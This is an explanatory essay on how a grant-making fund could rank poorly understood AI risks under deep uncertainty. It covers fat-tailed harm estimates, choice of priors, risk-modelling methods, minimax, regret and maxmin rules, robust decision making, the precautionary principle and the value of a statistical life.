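Greater uncertainty about the scale of a harm raises its average if the middle estimate stays the same. If a disaster is equally likely to kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, the middle case is 100 deaths and the average is 370. If it is equally likely to kill 1, 100 or 10,000 people, the middle case is still 100 but the average is 3,367. The low case can't fall below zero, so dividing it by ten removes only 9 deaths, while multiplying the high case by ten adds 9,000.

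There is a standard formula for this. Let x be the natural logarithm of the harm, so that adding 1 to x multiplies the harm by about 2.72. If x follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then:

mean harm = exp(m + s²/2)

When m is zero, the median harm is always 1. The mean harm is about 1.6 when s is 1, about 7 when s is 2, 90 when s is 3 and nearly 3,000 when s is 4.

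Often nobody knows s either. Suppose the fund thinks there is a 99% chance that s is 1 and a 1% chance that it is 4. The mean harm is then (0.99 × 1.65) + (0.01 × 2,981), or about 31, and 95% of it comes from the 1% chance that s is 4.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its extreme for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considered a society that has to estimate s from past observations. Disasters are rare, so the observations can make a large s improbable but can't rule it out. As s grows, its probability falls slowly (like one divided by a power of s), while the harm from the worst outcomes grows exponentially, which more than offsets the falling probability. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", there is then no upper limit on how much the society should give up now for one more guaranteed unit of consumption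 in the future, for any finite number of observations.

A distribution has a "fat tail" if the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. To show that fat tails could matter in practice, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They gave roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After including the greenhouse gases that the warming itself would release, he estimated roughly a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that, other things being equal, the vaguer the small probabilities of extreme events are, the more seriously we should take them.

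Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was useless, so he set a floor below which consumption could not fall. He linked the floor to how much a society would pay to avoid destruction, and in his examples it was 1% or 0.1% of present consumption. The answer is then finite, but it can still be enormous, and it depends on where the floor is set. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way around this problem was strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. We have such knowledge for job losses in a single industry, but not for gradual disempowerment, which could affect every institution at once.

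### How strong is the dismal theorem?

The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought Weitzman's conditions were too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, the chance of consumption falling to about c is proportional to cᵏ when c is small, and the utility of that consumption is proportional to −c¹⁻ᵅ, where α measures how averse people are to risk. The expected loss is finite if α is less than k + 2. It becomes infinite only if the tail is very fat (small k) or people are very averse to risk (large α).

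Nordhaus also found the assumption about utility unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. He also examined historical collapses in consumption and concluded that their tail wasn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. This evidence is less reassuring for AI, because the worst AI scenarios involve changes that have never happened.

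His most useful objection for a fund is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. Suppose the worst asteroids would do unlimited damage but nobody could stop them. They would dominate the expected harm but make no difference to what anyone should do. Similarly, the worst forms of social disruption should affect the fund's choice only if a grant could make them less likely or less severe.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, defended part of Weitzman's argument. He extended the model to include policies whose results are uncertain, and found that the expected loss can again be infinite. This happens whenever risk aversion exceeds 1.5, if policy doesn't thin the tail of the temperature distribution and damage rises with the square of temperature, as in Nordhaus's own climate model. Weitzman set risk aversion at 2. But Millner accepted the objection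 to the utility function. With a different but plausible function, the loss becomes finite and depends much less on the tail. He concluded that the dispute is about how bad a society should consider a catastrophe, which more climate data can't settle.

Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about the technical details. The simple idea still applies to a fund that counts deaths. A few extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected deaths, even though expected deaths can't be infinite because deaths can't exceed the world's population.

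Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether extreme scenarios affect a decision. Suppose officials are deciding how far from a fault line people must build. They first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and settle on 100 metres. Then they repeat the analysis including earthquakes ten times rarer, then a hundred times rarer. If the answer stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the extremes. If it levels off slowly, the extremes matter. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, there is no best distance, and the officials must choose a cutoff for some other reason. A fund could test its ranking the same way, by adding worse and less likely scenarios until the order stopped changing.

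### One ranking, two priors

Discounting weak estimates lowers a poorly understood risk in the ranking, while accounting for possible extreme harm raises it. An invented example shows how these effects combine. Harm is measured relative to a typical AI risk, which has a harm of 1 and therefore a natural log harm of 0. Analysts estimate the log harm of risk A, which they understand well, at 3, with a standard error of 0.5. They estimate the log harm of risk B, which they understand poorly, at 4, with a standard error of 2. These estimates put A at about 20 times the typical harm and B at about 55 times.

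The fund's prior is that the log harms of AI risks follow a normal distribution centred on 0, with a spread (standard deviation) of t. For an estimate y with error e, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the weight that the estimate deserves: w = t² ÷ (t² + e²).
2. Move the estimate towards the prior. The new central value is m = w × y, because the prior is centred on 0.
3. Find the remaining uncertainty, which is a variance of v = w × e².
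4. Convert back to ordinary harm: mean harm = exp(m + v/2).

If the prior spread is 1, the weight for A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, while the weight for B is only 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the spread is 3, the weights are 9 ÷ 9.25 ≈ 0.97 and 9 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.69. The remaining steps give these results:

| Prior spread | Risk | Weight w | Central value m | Variance v | m + v/2 | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
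| 1 | A | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 12 |
| 1 | B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 0.97 | 2.92 | 0.24 | 3.04 | 21 |
| 3 | B | 0.69 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 4.15 | 64 |

A's mean harm is almost four times B's with the narrow prior, but B's is three times A's with the wide prior. The estimates and their errors are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on the prior.

The two risks switch places in the ranking when the spread is about 1.96. A spread of 1 means that about 95% of AI risks cause between one seventh and seven times the typical harm. At a spread of 1.96, that factor of seven becomes about 46, and at 3 it becomes about 360. The fund therefore has to judge how much harm varies across AI risks before it can say which of these two is worse.

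B leads under the wide prior only because of its extreme outcomes. Its central value is lower than A's (2.77 versus 2.92), but its worst 5% of outcomes account for about half of its mean harm, compared with about an eighth for A. If the fund had good reason to think that neither risk could do more than 40 times the typical harm, the two would be roughly level.

### Where could the prior come from?

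*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician whose work overlaps with Smith and Winkler's, notes that both bodies of work use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this method, the estimates help set the prior that is used to adjust them. Someone who has estimates for hundreds of similar options, and knows how large their errors typically are, can use the spread of the estimates to work out roughly how much the true values vary.

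This is much harder with two estimates. Values of 3 and 4 are about 14 times as probable with a spread of 3 as with a spread of 1, which seems to favour the wide prior and so risk B. That evidence is weaker than it looks if the fund chose A and B because they had the highest estimates on a long list, since it should then expect high values whatever the spread. The centre of the prior is also uncertain. If the fund kept the spread at 1 but centred the prior on 3.5 instead of 0, the mean harms would be about 24 for A and 55 for B, and B would again rank first.

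People will also disagree about which risks are comparable. A sceptic might compare social disruption from AI with earlier predictions that a new machine would ruin society, most of which were wrong, and choose a prior that makes extreme harm very unlikely. Someone else might compare it with industrialisation, which changed work, politics and family life across continents, and choose a much wider prior. Both could accept the same evidence about AI and still rank the risks differently.

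The fund should at least apply the same standard to estimates that are equally weak. If it uses a narrow prior to rank social disruption lower, it should apply the same scepticism to loss of control.

### Reporting the strength of knowledge

A single figure for expected harm doesn't show how well supported it is, so some risk researchers want analysts to report the strength of knowledge beside it. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, argues that a description of risk is incomplete without an account of the knowledge behind the probabilities. In a simple grading he has promoted, knowledge is weak if the analysis relies on heavily simplified assumptions, reliable data are scarce, experts disagree, or nobody understands the processes well enough to model them. It is strong only if the analysis does well on all of these.

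The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale expresses probability, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. In its 2007 assessment, which Weitzman quotes, the IPCC said that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2°C to 4.5°C. It also warned that much higher values were possible but that models matched observations less well there, so readers could see that less was known about the extreme values than about the middle of the range.

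Using such a system, a fund could record that A's mean harm ranges from 12 to 21 and B's from 3 to 64, depending on the prior, and that knowledge is strong for A and weak for B. A board member could then see that B might be much worse than A, but that the fund can't tell whether it is. If the report gave only one mean for each risk, the board would see one risk ranked clearly above the other and might not realise that the choice of prior had produced that ranking.

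If the analyst has already moved B's estimate towards the prior because the evidence is weak, the board should not mark B down again for a knowledge grade of "weak", because that would count the same weakness twice. The grade also doesn't indicate whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

### How researchers model AI risks

Researchers are trying to replace guesses about AI risks with explicit models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed this work and held a workshop with 22 experts. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), discusses three main approaches.

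The oldest of these methods is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study used it to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear plant. Analysts drew fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They also drew event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They gave each branch a probability and combined the probabilities.

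This method suits machines whose possible failures people can list in advance. Such a list is harder to make for a general-purpose AI system, so Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method for AI by having assessors work through the system's capabilities and trace how each could lead to harm. The adapted version gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and requires assessors to write down their assumptions.

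The method is also weak when the danger comes from people because a terrorist, unlike a failing pump, can study the defences and choose when and where to attack. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this makes conventional assessment generally unjustified for terrorism. Their criticism applies to biological attacks and cyberattacks that use AI, even though these are among the better understood AI risks.

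Scenario models describe one kind of attack and estimate each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected damage rises to $60 million, and $40 million of that is due to AI. This calculation separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway, a distinction the Delphi survey left each expert to make. In a method by Murray and colleagues, experts use test scores to estimate how much AI changes each step, and a computer draws thousands of combinations of values to produce a range of possible damage.

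Many of these risk models assume that the steps are independent, which can greatly change the estimate. Suppose an attack has four steps and an AI model has a 50% chance of being good enough at each. If the chances are independent, it can complete all four about 6% of the time. If an AI model that is good at one step is always good at the rest, it can complete all four 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues think that these skills probably rise together. But modelling the connections is laborious, since a risk model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be connected, and one with ten has 45.

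Bayesian networks represent such connections directly. Each quantity is a point in a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. When new evidence such as a test result arrives, the analyst can update every connected probability. But the tables grow quickly with the number of causes. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

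An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly represent something that eventually makes itself worse. This complicates models of cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders respond to each other, but is a more basic problem for social disruption, which may depend on loops such as the one between wealth and political influence. Modellers can represent these loops by using a separate copy of the network for each year, but they would then need even more probabilities.

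Researchers can't properly check any of the models against results, as an insurer can check a flood model against past floods, because there are no records of AI catastrophes. They can test individual steps, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and see whether the answer changes much when they alter an uncertain assumption. They can also compare several models. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguards would reduce it most, and this could be enough for choosing a safeguard. The match is less reassuring if both models rely on the same experts or leave out the same scenarios.

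Omitted scenarios also make the totals hard to compare. Participants in the workshop warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they add up only the scenarios that someone chose to model. A lower bound can still show which step of an attack to block, but it is a poor basis for comparing cyberattacks with social disruption, since nobody knows how much risk either estimate leaves out.

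Jackson and colleagues cover only the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and some parts of loss of control. They leave out labour displacement, though they note that some of their methodological questions may also apply to it. So the better-known risks are also the ones researchers are modelling. Poor data can't fully explain this, because employment figures are good and cyberattack records often don't show whether AI was involved.

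Modelling only the priority risks could affect a ranking. Suppose someone modelled risk B and halved its error from 2 to 1, and the estimate stayed at 4. B's mean harm would rise from about 3 to about 9 with the narrow prior, but fall from 64 to 57 with the wide one. A fund with a narrow prior should expect the estimate to fall when someone studies B more closely. But until someone does, B will stay near the bottom of that fund's list whether or not it belongs there.

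## How should one choose when no probability can be trusted?

Ranking risks by expected harm requires at least a rough prior, and a different prior can reverse the order. Economists and philosophers have devised other rules for people who don't trust any single probability. These rules can rank risks differently from the same figures for the possible losses, so a fund that gives up on probabilities still has to choose a rule.

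### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones comes from a game with two urns. *The Ellsberg Paradox*, a blog post that quotes a 2002 New Yorker article, describes the game. Each urn holds 100 balls. The known urn has 50 red and 50 black, while the unknown urn has red and black balls in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player draws one ball from either urn and wins $100 if it is red. Many people choose the known urn, and many of them choose it again when the prize is for a black ball instead.

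No probability fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red should think the unknown urn has less than a 50% chance of producing a red ball, but if they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they should think that chance is more than 50%. On the standard theory, a single bet on the unknown urn is an even chance, like a single toss of the bent coin.

The standard theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for rational choice. Anyone who obeys them acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people break these axioms and don't wish to conform to them. He called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought a simple rule could describe it.

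Critics of this behaviour point out that a fair coin can remove the ambiguity. The player bets on red after heads and black after tails. If the unknown urn holds 80 red balls, the chance of winning is (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%), which is 50%, and it would be 50% for any other mixture. The player then has no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

An aversion to ambiguity can also cost money. Suppose someone holds two tickets on the same draw from the unknown urn, one paying $100 for red and the other $100 for black. Together the tickets are certain to pay $100. An owner who dislikes ambiguity and values each ticket separately at $40 might sell each for $41, giving up a certain $100 for $82. They can avoid this mistake by valuing the tickets together.

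These objections are good reasons to consider all of one's bets together, and a fund should likewise judge its grants as a package. But they don't prove that an ambiguity-averse person must settle on one probability. Flipping the coin also removes all the ambiguity only because the prizes for red and black are equal, and the stakes in real decisions rarely are.

### Three grants and two outcomes

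Suppose the fund can spend its $10 million on a known risk such as biological weapons, spend it on social disruption, or split it equally between the two. It doesn't know whether disruption will be severe or mild. In this invented example, a perfect use of the money would prevent 160 units of harm if disruption is severe and 80 if it is mild. The loss from a grant is how much of that harm it fails to prevent.

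Work on the known risk prevents 60 units of loss whether disruption is severe or mild, leaving 100 units if it is severe and 20 if it is mild. Work on disruption prevents 120 units if disruption is severe, leaving 40, but only 20 if it is mild, leaving 60. Splitting the money prevents slightly more than the average of the two, because the first few million dollars in each field do the most good.

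| Grant | Loss if disruption is severe | Loss if disruption is mild | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Disruption | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Split | 65 | 35 | 65 | 25 |

Under the worst-case rule, or minimax, one chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The fund would give everything to work on disruption, because it then can't lose more than 60. That worst loss comes when disruption is mild, since the money was then needed for the known risk.

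This rule ignores likelihood. If severe disruption had a one-in-a-million chance, the fund would still choose work on disruption and almost certainly lose 60 when it could have lost 20. The rule also ignores everything except the worst outcome. Moving from work on disruption to the split would raise the worst loss by only 5 and reduce the loss by 25 if disruption turned out to be mild.

Being cautious about each decision separately can also be reckless overall. If a $10 million fund had 20 programme officers and each held back $500,000 for the worst emergency in their own field, the fund would have nothing left for grants.

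Savage proposed a different rule, which is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible from any listed option in the same circumstances. If disruption is severe, the best grant loses 40, so the regret from funding the known risk is 60. If disruption is mild, the best grant loses 20, so the regret from funding work on disruption is 40. The split's regret is never above 25, so someone following Savage's rule should choose the split.

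Climate researchers use this rule to choose between policies when they disagree about which model is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) considers 100 versions of a model of the climate and the economy. The researchers found the best policy for each version, then looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. They averaged over the uncertain numbers within each version and used regret only across versions. A fund could likewise use probabilities for the steps of a cyberattack, where it has some evidence, and regret for the choice between rival accounts of social disruption.

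The weakness of the regret rule is that the choice can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose another applicant proposes an emergency plan that is useful only in severe disruption. It would lose 15 if disruption is severe and 80 if it is mild. The smallest possible loss in the severe case falls from 40 to 15, which increases the regret from the three original grants in that case:

| Grant | Regret if severe | Regret if mild | Greatest regret |
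|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Disruption | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Split | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Emergency plan | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The fund rejects the emergency plan but now gives all its money to work on disruption instead of splitting it, even though none of the three original grants has become better or worse. An applicant could exploit this by submitting a second proposal just to make the first one look better. A defender of the rule could reply that the emergency plan shows how much harm is preventable, and that the fund should care about this. But the fund would need a way to decide which proposals to count, and the regret rule doesn't provide one.

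### When only a range is known

The fund may know something about the probability even if it can't give an exact figure. Let p be the probability that disruption is severe. The expected losses are:

- known risk: 20 + 80p
- split: 35 + 30p
- disruption: 60 − 20p

Funding the known risk has the lowest expected loss when p is below 30%, splitting the grant when p is between 30% and 50%, and funding disruption when p is above 50%. A fund that was sure p lay between 10% and 25% could therefore choose the known risk without a more precise estimate, and people who disagree about p may still agree on the grant if their estimates fall within the same range.

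If the range is 10% to 40%, it includes values that favour the known risk and values that favour the split. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule for such cases in 1989. In their notation, the value of an option f is:

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C }

Here C is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker takes seriously, and u measures how good each outcome is. For each option, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility under every distribution in C and keeps the lowest value. They then choose the option whose lowest value is highest, which is why economists call the rule maxmin.

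If outcomes are measured as losses instead of utilities, the fund finds the highest expected loss for each grant and chooses the grant where it is lowest. The highest expected loss is 52 for the known risk, when p is 40%, and 58 for disruption, when p is 10%. For the split it is 47, when p is 40%, so the fund should choose the split.

The maxmin rule also fits the choices that Ellsberg described. If the player thinks the unknown urn's chance of producing a red ball could be anything from 30% to 70%, the lowest expected prize is $30 whether the player bets on red or black. The known urn has an expected prize of $50, so the rule favors it.

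Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they followed this rule. They kept most of the usual requirements, such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). They also assumed that people dislike uncertainty, meaning that someone indifferent between two uncertain options considers a mixture of them at least as good as either. But the proof doesn't provide the range, so two funds with the same evidence could use different ranges.

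The choice depends heavily on the ends of the range. The fund should choose the known risk if the highest plausible probability is 29%, but the split if it is 31%. With a range from 0% to 100%, the maxmin rule becomes the worst-case rule and the fund should choose disruption. Under the maxmin rule, the fund also judges each grant at the probability least favourable to that grant. In this example, it compares the split at 40% with disruption at 10%, although the probability can't be both.

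The choice also depends on why the fund is cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion (deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear) from risk avoidance (giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are clear). If researchers established that severe disruption had exactly a 25% chance, the expected loss would be 40 for the known risk and 42.5 for the split. A fund that was cautious only because the probability was unclear should then switch to the known risk, whereas one that wanted to avoid a loss of 100 might still prefer the split. Paying to learn the probability is therefore worth more to the ambiguity-averse fund.

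### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making is a procedure for finding where a plan fails and improving it. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for "deep uncertainty", in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on what their actions will lead to and how likely the consequences are. RAND uses it to help officials plan water supplies, energy systems and coastal defences. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the analysts don't use their models to describe a single best-estimate future.

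Planners simulate a plan's results in hundreds or thousands of different futures. A computer then looks for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails. The planners revise the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. They often add a signpost, an event or trend to watch for, and agree in advance how the plan will change if it appears.

The fund's choice illustrates the procedure. Suppose disruption could fall anywhere between mild and severe, with losses changing in proportion, and the fund wants to lose no more than 50. The split meets this target only in the milder half of the futures, while putting everything into disruption work meets it only in the more severe half. The fund could therefore start with the split and move everything to disruption work if the signposts show disruption heading past the halfway point. If the warning comes in time, this plan will meet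 the target in every simulated future.

But the warning might come too late, or it might be a false alarm. Junior hiring has declined, for example, but AI may not be the cause, so a signpost based on that decline could have moved the fund's money for the wrong reason. The fund also can't recover grants it has already made.

Researchers at RAND used the full procedure in an early study to compare climate policies in 1,611 simulated futures. All of these reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A carbon tax alone worked best if climate damage was low and clean technologies spread easily. In most other cases, a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology worked better. When the combination did worse, the difference was small, but the tax alone could do much worse. People could therefore support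 the combination without agreeing on how much damage climate change would do. The researchers then ran a computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

Counting futures can reintroduce the probabilities that the method is supposed to avoid. If disruption is mild in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures, a plan that works only when disruption is mild will look robust, even though the analysts may have chosen those futures for their variety, not their likelihood. All the futures also come from the same model. If the model omits the influence of wealth on politics, for example, simulating a million futures won't reveal a failure that depends on that influence.

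The closest completed application to AI policy concerns self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two of Lempert's co-authors, studied whether regulators should allow the cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers or wait until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) simulated 500 futures. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them, partly because cars improve faster when they drive more. In one example, introducing cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average driver saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars.

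Kalra and Groves acknowledged that agreement across 500 futures does not settle the question, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. They concluded that the best policy was probably somewhere between introducing self-driving cars early and waiting until they are nearly perfect. Their study was also easier than a comparison of AI risks would be, because road deaths are familiar and easy to count.

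No published study appears to have used robust decision making to choose between AI weapons risks and social disruption. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal to simulate tens of thousands of AI scenarios, reports no known attempt to do this for AI governance. It suggests including shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports, and warns that think tanks adapting the same model might all fail in the same way. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) applies large-scale simulation to AI policy, but simulation is only one part of robust decision making.

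Other researchers recommend the approach but have not run it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use it to decide which emergency capabilities to build. Priority would go to capabilities that are useful in many futures and to those that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. This could help with social disruption, because a government can prepare to support people who lose their incomes even if it does not know whether AI, a cyberattack or a financial crash will be the cause.

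*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure file plans for how they would respond to a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations that disagree about the probability of a disaster could still file plans, because they would only have to say what they would do if it happened.

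Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to prevent a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. This could be a particular problem for accumulative risks, since nobody knows how much lost trust or concentrated power a society can withstand. Funders who agree on the danger might each hold back because they doubt that the others will pay.

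### The precautionary principle

In environmental policy, the usual response to poorly understood threats is the precautionary principle. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature contains a strong version, which says that an activity should not proceed until people fully understand its potential harmful effects.

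The weak version of the precautionary principle would stop a government from ignoring job losses just because nobody had proved that AI caused them. But the government could still choose to spend its money on protecting against biological weapons, since the evidence for that risk is also incomplete. The strong version goes further than the EU Code's recital on precaution. It would prevent a company from releasing a model until people understood its effects on society, and they might never understand them.

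Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because each might cause harm. Releasing an AI model might help someone attack a hospital's computers, but withholding it might leave the hospital without a tool that would have found the security flaw before the attacker did. The weak version avoids this problem, but critics find it trivial, since few people think a government must wait for complete certainty before acting.

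The philosopher Stephen Gardiner responded in 2006 by limiting the principle to situations that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's account of when worst-case reasoning makes sense. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about doing better than the result they can guarantee, and the other options must carry a risk of an unacceptable result. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes.

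A hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom and has other food meets these conditions. They don't know how likely the mushroom is to be poisonous, and eating it could kill them but would at best make dinner slightly better. The other food could also be contaminated, but the hiker has no particular reason to expect that, so the principle rules out only the mushroom.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who writes about the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it justifies precaution. But it's unclear how to apply this test to AI. Requiring a precedent would exclude both gradual disempowerment and large-scale loss of control, while requiring only a described causal path would include both. Small changes in the standard can also have large effects, because a worst-case rule gives no weight to a scenario just below the standard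 but may give all the weight to one just above it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein by requiring consistency: the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. If a plausible path to disaster is enough to justify banning a model, the ban itself must not have a plausible path to an equally serious disaster. If it does, the regulator must use a more demanding version of the principle, such as one that requires stronger evidence of the threat. When several precautions pass this test, Steel recommends the one with the fewest harmful side effects.

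*There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule. It argues that practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. In fog, for instance, a captain can slow down, post a lookout or stay further from the rocks, and it would be strange to ask which of these is most precautionary. This is sensible advice for a captain, who can do all three, but it is less useful to a fund with $10 million, which has to give up one precaution to pay for another.

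### When both risks may be catastrophic

Gardiner's conditions fit the fund's choice badly if both the known risk and social disruption could be catastrophic. Unlike the hiker, who can guarantee an acceptable dinner, the fund can't guarantee an acceptable result, because a grant to reduce one risk leaves the other catastrophe possible. The fund also cares a great deal about doing better than the worst case, for example if work on biological weapons could save a million lives in a world where disruption turns out to be mild.

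The worst-case rule gives little guidance here either. Suppose an attack and severe disruption would each do 500 units of harm, and a grant would reduce the harm from one of them by 100. In the worst case both happen, and the total harm is 900 whichever grant the fund makes. The grants therefore tie, even if the attack is a hundred times more likely than the disruption. If one grant would reduce the harm by 101 units, the fund would have to choose it under this rule, however unlikely the harm it addresses.

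Under Steel's requirement, by contrast, if a plausible causal path is enough to justify precaution, both risks qualify and the fund has no reason to prefer either. The fund could demand stronger evidence, such as successful tests on current models. Biological weapons might still qualify, but gradual disempowerment probably wouldn't. The fund would then be favouring the better-understood risk because researchers can test for it, which is a strange result for a principle about acting on incomplete evidence and the same bias that critics of OpenAI's criteria might complain about.

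The difficulty is partly due to the fixed budget. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a model can require the developer both to protect against biological misuse and to report how employers are using the model, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which catastrophe would be worse.

Some precautions do conflict, however. A government might allow only two or three closely supervised companies to build the most capable models, to make it harder for terrorists to obtain them. This could also concentrate power in those companies and in the government. A regulator who refused to estimate probabilities would have no good way to decide whether the protection was worth the concentration of power. Even a rough judgement that one danger is much more likely than the other would be more useful than a rule that treats both as merely possible.

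## How can deaths be compared with damage to institutions?

The fund's two applicants want to prevent different kinds of harm, so better probabilities alone wouldn't settle its choice. Suppose the fund knew that a grant for work on biological weapons would prevent exactly 1,000 deaths, and that a grant for work on social disruption would keep one country's courts independent for ten years. It still couldn't rank the grants until it decided how many deaths would be as bad as ten years without independent courts. It could avoid that decision only if one grant prevented more harm of both kinds.

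Choosing between preventing deaths and protecting institutions implies a number for how the two compare, though many people dislike giving one. If a fund protects the courts instead of preventing 1,000 deaths, it has treated the loss of the courts as at least as bad as those deaths, whether or not its board would say so.

### What the Delphi scale implies about a death

The top level of the Delphi study's severity scale lists a million deaths alongside $100 billion in losses. If those two thresholds are equally bad, one death is as bad as losing $100,000 ($100 billion ÷ 1,000,000).

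American officials use a higher figure, called the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million, which is 142 times the figure implied by the Delphi scale. At this value, a million deaths are as bad as losing $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,000 deaths.

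Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, not from the price at which someone would agree to die. They can do this because safety affects many private decisions, including which jobs people take and which products they buy, as the US Department of Transportation noted in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

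The official figure is a poor guide to the worst AI risks. It is based on small, familiar dangers in a rich country, and people might value preventing a million deaths at once quite differently. It also rises with income, which partly explains why it has grown from $9.1 million in 2012. A global fund that calculated a separate value for each country would count a death in Malawi for much less than a death in Norway, and few boards would accept that. Still, a 142-fold gap is too large for these problems to explain.

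The Delphi scale is also internally inconsistent. Its "severe" level starts at 100 deaths or a loss of $100 million, which implies $1 million per death, ten times the figure at the top level. The "severe" level also includes a leak of personal data from more than a million people. The scale's example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure is "multiple countries without power". Read literally, that covers the April 2025 blackout across Spain and Portugal, which ended within about a day.

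Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms their scale places at the same level may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale places beside one million deaths, might belong beside 100 million. A fund that agrees would conclude that the scale understates the worst outcomes of power centralisation by a factor of 100.

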